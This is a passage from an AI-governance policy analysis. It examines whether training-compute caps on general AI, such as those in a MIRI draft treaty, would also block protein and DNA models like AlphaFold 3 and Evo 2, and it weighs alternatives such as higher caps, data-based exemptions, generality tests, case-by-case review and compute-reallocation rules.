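So far the limits have stayed still while the models grew. A cap on general AI may have to move as well. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a cap meant to hold general AI at the same level would have to fall threefold a year too:

cap after t years = starting cap ÷ 3^t

A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 3.7 × 10^22 after three, which is just below the central estimate of AlphaFold 3's training compute. The table gives the same calculation for higher starting points.

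| Starting cap (FLOP) | Falls to AlphaFold 3's compute after | Falls to AlphaFold 2's compute after |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.9 years | 5.3 years |
| 10^25 | 5.0 years | 7.4 years |
| 10^26 | 7.1 years | 9.5 years |

Given the uncertainty in the compute estimates, the 10^24 FLOP cap would fall to AlphaFold 3's training compute in 1.8 to 3.9 years and to AlphaFold 2's in 4.5 to 6.5 years. Each tenfold increase in the starting cap adds only 2.1 years. The MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP would reach AlphaFold 2's training compute after about 13 months if it fell at the same rate.

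These times are for retraining the existing tools. Successors would reach the cap sooner if they used more training compute. If the training compute of structure predictors grows 2.2-fold a year while the cap falls threefold, the ratio of the cap to that compute shrinks 6.6-fold each year. With a cap that starts at 10^24, a model line that starts at AlphaFold 3's training compute would reach the cap in about 20 months. One that starts at 2 × 10^23, the low end of the central estimate for OpenDDE, would reach it in about ten.

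Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hardware. The smallest cluster that inspectors need to monitor would also shrink threefold each year. At that rate, the draft's limit of 16 H100s would fall below the eight H100-equivalents used to train AlphaFold 2 within eight months, and would reach a single H100 after two and a half years. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

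This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts AI research as well as training. If the restrictions stopped methods from improving, the cap could stay at 10^24 FLOP and AlphaFold 3 would keep its 25-fold margin. If they only slowed progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, a cap lowered at the same rate would fall to AlphaFold 3's training compute in about 12 years and to AlphaFold 2's in about 22. Biologists who want to keep training their own models would benefit from restrictions on general AI research, as long as they did not also block better methods for proteins.

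A single discovery could still remove much of the margin. If another advance saved as much compute as the transformer did, roughly sevenfold, a 10^24 cap would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10^23 to hold capability steady. That equals the highest estimate for AlphaFold 3 and is probably below OpenDDE's total. Under the draft, the Director-General could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A laboratory planning a run of several months would have to allow for such a change.

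Better methods for structure prediction would offset some of the fall. If the compute needed to match AlphaFold 2 halved every year while the cap fell threefold, the margin would shrink only 1.5-fold a year and last about 14 years instead of five. There is little evidence on how fast biological methods improve. The smaller ESM C achieved a two- to fourfold saving over ESM-2 15B, but it came at least two years later, so the improvement was slower than threefold a year. SeedFold also has a version in which the compute for the most compute-intensive step grows with the square of a protein's length instead of the cube, which saves the most on long proteins.

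## Whether a compute limit can tell narrow tools from general ones

AlphaFold falls below most compute limits because its training runs were small, not because it is a narrow tool. Several general language models took less compute to train than the largest protein models, so no single limit would allow all the protein models and block all the general ones. A rule meant to stop general models but allow protein tools needs a second criterion, such as the training data, the model's abilities or the kind of work the developer is doing. All of these are harder to verify than the number of operations used in training.

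### Small general models beside biological ones

If DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 with 10,000 times as much compute, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the model would exceed the 10^26 threshold in American state laws, even though it would still output only the positions of atoms. AlphaFold 3's actual 4 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a text model with 1 billion parameters on about 6.7 trillion tokens, and that model would fall below any compute limit that AlphaFold 3 falls below.

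GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has just under 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The 6ND rule gives an estimate of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for its training compute, between the figures for AlphaFold 3 and ESM3. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists estimates for several later models. The table combines these with the figures for biological models.

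| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Structure predictor | 3 × 10^21 |
| AlphaFold 3 (provisional) | Structure predictor | 4 × 10^22 |
| ESM-2 15B | Protein | 5–9 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 3 4B (provisional) | General | 1 × 10^23 |
| ESM C 6B | Protein | 2.37 × 10^23 |
| Gemma-7B | General | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | General | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein | 6 × 10^23 |
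| ESM3 98B | Protein | 1.07 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-72B | General | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 40B | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 |
| Falcon-180B | General | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3-70B | General | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Evo 2 was trained with more compute than GPT-3, Qwen-72B and both Gemma models, so any limit that allows it also allows them. xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 also took more compute than GPT-3, so a limit that excludes GPT-3 would exclude them as well as Evo 2.

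A compute limit could once have separated structure predictors from general models. A limit of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would have excluded GPT-3 and allowed AlphaFold 3, even by the highest estimate of AlphaFold 3's compute. But it would also allow Gemma 3 4B, a general model that Google released in March 2025. Gemma 3 4B has about 4 billion parameters and reportedly trained on 4 trillion tokens, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. Google described it as competitive with Gemma 2 27B, a model from the previous year that took roughly 20 times as much compute. Part of the saving came from training the small model to imitate a larger one, whose compute is not included in the 10^23 figure. The limit would probably exclude OpenDDE, the 2026 model similar to AlphaFold 3, because it probably took more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

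*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of this trend. As training gets cheaper, more developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can achieve more (the performance effect). Small general models will therefore keep improving at the compute levels that biologists use, and the largest models will improve too.

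The overlap is a problem for a cap only if small general models are dangerous. Scher and colleagues don't try to exclude all of these models, and GPT-3 is not a step towards the superintelligence they want to prevent. But if better methods forced governments to lower the cap, it would restrict the biological models as well as the small general ones.

General models have also begun to do protein work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, these models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code, and an internal model matched or beat specialised models on many design tasks. Predicting a complete protein structure remained a clear weakness. OpenAI reported these results itself, and specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates for its laboratory tests. The results suggest that a model's usefulness to biologists doesn't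 reliably show that it is narrow.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. They would use training compute to identify a few general models, which developers and regulators would then test. The results would determine which protective measures to require. A developer might have to secure a model as a precaution, but could relax the measures if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

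Rules in other fields use similar thresholds. For example, the EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although the number of users doesn't show that a platform is harmful. The EU AI Act lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP.

If a cap forbids a training run, nobody can test the resulting model and show that it would have been safe. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine which measures a developer must take, except at high thresholds that affect only a few well-resourced companies. That exception might cover a cap far above today's largest runs, but it is a poor fit for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which developers of biological models have already passed.

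Heim and Koessler are also unsure whether separate thresholds for biology make sense. They would first ask whether more compute reliably makes models in that field riskier, and then how many developers a threshold would cover. They think data quality matters much more for specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2 than for general models. These tools need so little compute that a threshold low enough to include them could also apply to many laboratories.

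### What compute leaves out

Gupta and colleagues argue that regulators should pay more attention to data. They compare two models that outline objects in images. UniLSeg, which has 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while PaliGemma, a broader model with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4. A small specialised model can therefore beat a larger one at its own task, but this comparison is of the models' sizes, not their training compute. Gupta and colleagues also cite image classifiers that became more accurate within a year while using 42% fewer operations to process each image, but this doesn't show how much total training compute fell.

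*Beyond Compute* raises two further problems. A model can make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem and so achieve more than one would expect from its training compute. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra compute, for example by teaching it to use a web browser.

Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and look to other rules for those. To allow for later improvements to a model, they suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety buffer. They doubt that such improvements can make up for several generations of growth in training compute. They also argue that tests of ability are worse than compute as a first filter, partly because a developer could deliberately make a finished model underperform.

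The criticisms have different consequences for the two kinds of rule:

| Criticism | Effect on a reporting threshold | Effect on a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Small models can be dangerous | Their developers don't have to report | Their developers can train them freely |
| Large models can be harmless | The developer does some unnecessary paperwork | The developer loses the project |
| Later training and repeated attempts add ability | Tests of models above the threshold can measure the gains | Gains weaken the cap, because nobody has to test models below it |
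| Countries choose different numbers | A model may face duties in France but not in the United States | A treaty could set one number for all its members |

The second criticism is the most important for AlphaFold-class tools. Supporters of a cap can reply that, under a reporting rule, regulators might identify a dangerous model only after someone has trained it. That risk is a reason to accept that a cap will block some projects, but it also makes it more important to find an easy way to exempt the harmless ones.

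### Raising the cap

The simplest way to protect narrow tools is to set a higher cap. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would be more than four times Evo 2's training compute. An inspector would have to verify only the number of operations. Developers could not wrongly claim an exemption, because there would be none, but they could still under-report a run or split it into parts. An academic laboratory would need to calculate its training compute and keep its training logs.

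The disadvantage is that this cap would also allow every general model in the table above. Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, only about twice the cap. If developers each year need a third of the compute they needed the year before for the same ability, as Scher and colleagues assume, they could have matched GPT-4 under the cap about nine months after its release in 2023.

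### Exempting biological models

A domain exemption, which the MIRI draft lacks for biology, would keep the cap low but leave out biological models.

An exemption could be defined by a model's use or by its training data. One for "models used to design proteins" would be easy to abuse, because OpenAI could claim it for GPT-6. A rule based on training data is safer, but it would have to require that nearly all of the data be biological. If it required only a majority, developers could manipulate the proportions, as they could have under the 2023 US order.

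An inspector would then need access to the training data. Software can quickly recognise protein sequences, which use an alphabet of about 20 letters. A dishonest developer could encode English text in the same letters, so the inspector would also have to compare samples with public databases. This check would be easy for an academic laboratory that trains on public data, but a drug company with its own unpublished sequences would find it harder to prove that they were real.

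The inspector would also have to check what happened to the model later, because a company could train a large protein model under the exemption and then continue training it on text. The exemption should therefore end as soon as a developer adds general data. It should also leave any biosecurity rules in place, because a model that doesn't bring superintelligence closer could still help someone design a pathogen.

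### Testing for generality

Another option is to apply the cap only to models that can do many tasks, much as the EU limits its threshold to general-purpose models. Tools like AlphaFold would easily qualify for an exemption. An inspector could read the code before training and confirm that the model outputs atom coordinates. For a protein language model, the inspector could check that its vocabulary contains only amino acids and a few special symbols.

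Harder cases need tests after training, which is too late for a cap on training. Heim and Koessler also warn that proving a model lacks an ability is difficult, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A developer that has labelled a general model as a scientific assistant is the most likely to claim the exemption wrongly. An academic laboratory would have little to do if inspectors accepted code as evidence, but a full set of tests could take a small group weeks.

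According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed pacing AI development by how well models predict text. Such a limit would not apply to AlphaFold. But like other tests of ability, this one measures a model after training.

### Deciding case by case

An agency could judge each project separately, as it would under the MIRI draft's exemptions. This is the most flexible option and can handle models the drafters didn't foresee, but it also requires the most information. An inspector would have to understand the project's data, code and methods and the developer's plans, and would usually know less about them than the developer does. A large company with good lawyers and political support would be best placed to win an exemption it didn't deserve.

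This option would burden academic laboratories the most. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, OpenFold needed millions of dollars' worth of computing power and turned to drug companies to get it. The companies influence its research priorities and can use its models early. Such a project could lose its funding if a review took a long time, and an agency might also refuse to treat it as academic because of its sponsors.

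An agency could reduce the burden of review by offering quick approval to scientific projects that publish nearly all their code and results. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the same condition for companies that use reserved compute for safety research. A company would then have little reason to hide commercial research there, because its competitors would benefit too. OpenFold already publishes its source code and training data, so it would lose nothing by accepting the condition, while a drug-design company would probably prefer the slower review. The condition would be unsuitable for models that could help people make biological weapons.

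### Limiting activities instead of models

The last option is to limit how AI companies use their compute, rather than the size of their models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, let an independent auditor check the figures, and then move compute from "capabilities" research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They say they are not very confident in any of the proposal's details.

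Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on AI capabilities. This includes running experiments to improve algorithms, preparing data and "training more capable AIs". Research with minimal effects on capabilities is non-capabilities work. The definition doesn't mention protein models, and Larsen and Dean acknowledge many edge cases. The most sensible reading puts AlphaFold 3 in the non-capabilities group, because better structure predictions don't help a company build a better general model. A strict reader might still count AlphaFold 3 itself as a "more capable AI". ScaleFold's methods for training AlphaFold 2 faster could count as capabilities work if they also sped up the training of general models.

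*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a separate definition that treats "narrow product development" as non-capabilities work. A structure predictor would probably fit that category. But Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they are willing to drop the product category if it proves too hard to judge.

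How the rule classified protein models would hardly matter to a large company. AlphaFold 3's hardware was equivalent to about 81 H100s, or 0.08% of the total at a company with 100,000 H100s, and the allowance is 15%. Training Evo 2 would take about 1.6 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 0.2% of what those 100,000 chips provide in a year. But a company that trained only protein models would have to cut most of its research if the rule covered the company and counted its training as capabilities work.

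The auditor would have a lot to check. Under the website version of Dean and Larsen's (2026) proposal, companies would log every job with its owner, chips, code and data. They would also publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, describing about 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 4% of a company's compute went to non-capabilities research, as in their example, an AlphaFold 3 run would have a 46% chance of appearing in each report.

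A company might wrongly label general research as biology or move it to an outside partner, and Dean and Larsen list both among the loopholes that worry them most. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could hide about 2 million H100-hours every two weeks, more than enough to train Evo 2.

The proposal applies to AI companies, so an academic laboratory would have no new duties. But a university that did research for one of these companies might have to open its records to the auditor.

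*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also favours moving resources away from the riskiest research, but only after automated AI research passes a danger threshold. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, lists new AI applications as one possible use for those resources. A company might then have a reason to spend more on structure predictors.

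The proposal would do less than a low cap to stop large general models. A company using 15% of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could still perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in a year. Larsen and Dean see the delay the proposal would cause as time to prepare stronger measures.

### One mixed model under each rule

A hypothetical model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 6.7 trillion tokens split evenly between protein sequences and text, would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The protein half would use about as much compute as ESM3 and go through every known protein sequence more than twice. The text half would use about three times as much compute as GPT-3. The cap in the table is 10^24 FLOP unless the rule changes it.

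| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Cap with no exemption | Banned, at twice the limit |
| Cap raised to 10^25 | Allowed, at a fifth of the limit |
| Exemption for mostly biological data | Banned at exactly half, allowed with slightly more protein data |
| Exemption for almost entirely biological data | Banned |
| Exemption for models that fail a generality test | Banned if it can write about many subjects |
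| Case-by-case approval | Depends on the agency |
| 15% cap on capabilities work | Allowed for a large company, but all the compute probably counts as capabilities work |

Banning the combined text and protein model fits the purpose of the cap better than exempting it, because the text training alone could produce a capable general model, and adding protein data doesn't make that training any safer. An agency could ask the developer to remove the text, which would leave a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP.

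The developer could also train two models, one on proteins and one on text, with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP each. The MIRI draft would allow both with approval, because each would be below the ban threshold. The text model could then call the protein model as a tool, which would give users some of what the banned model would have offered.
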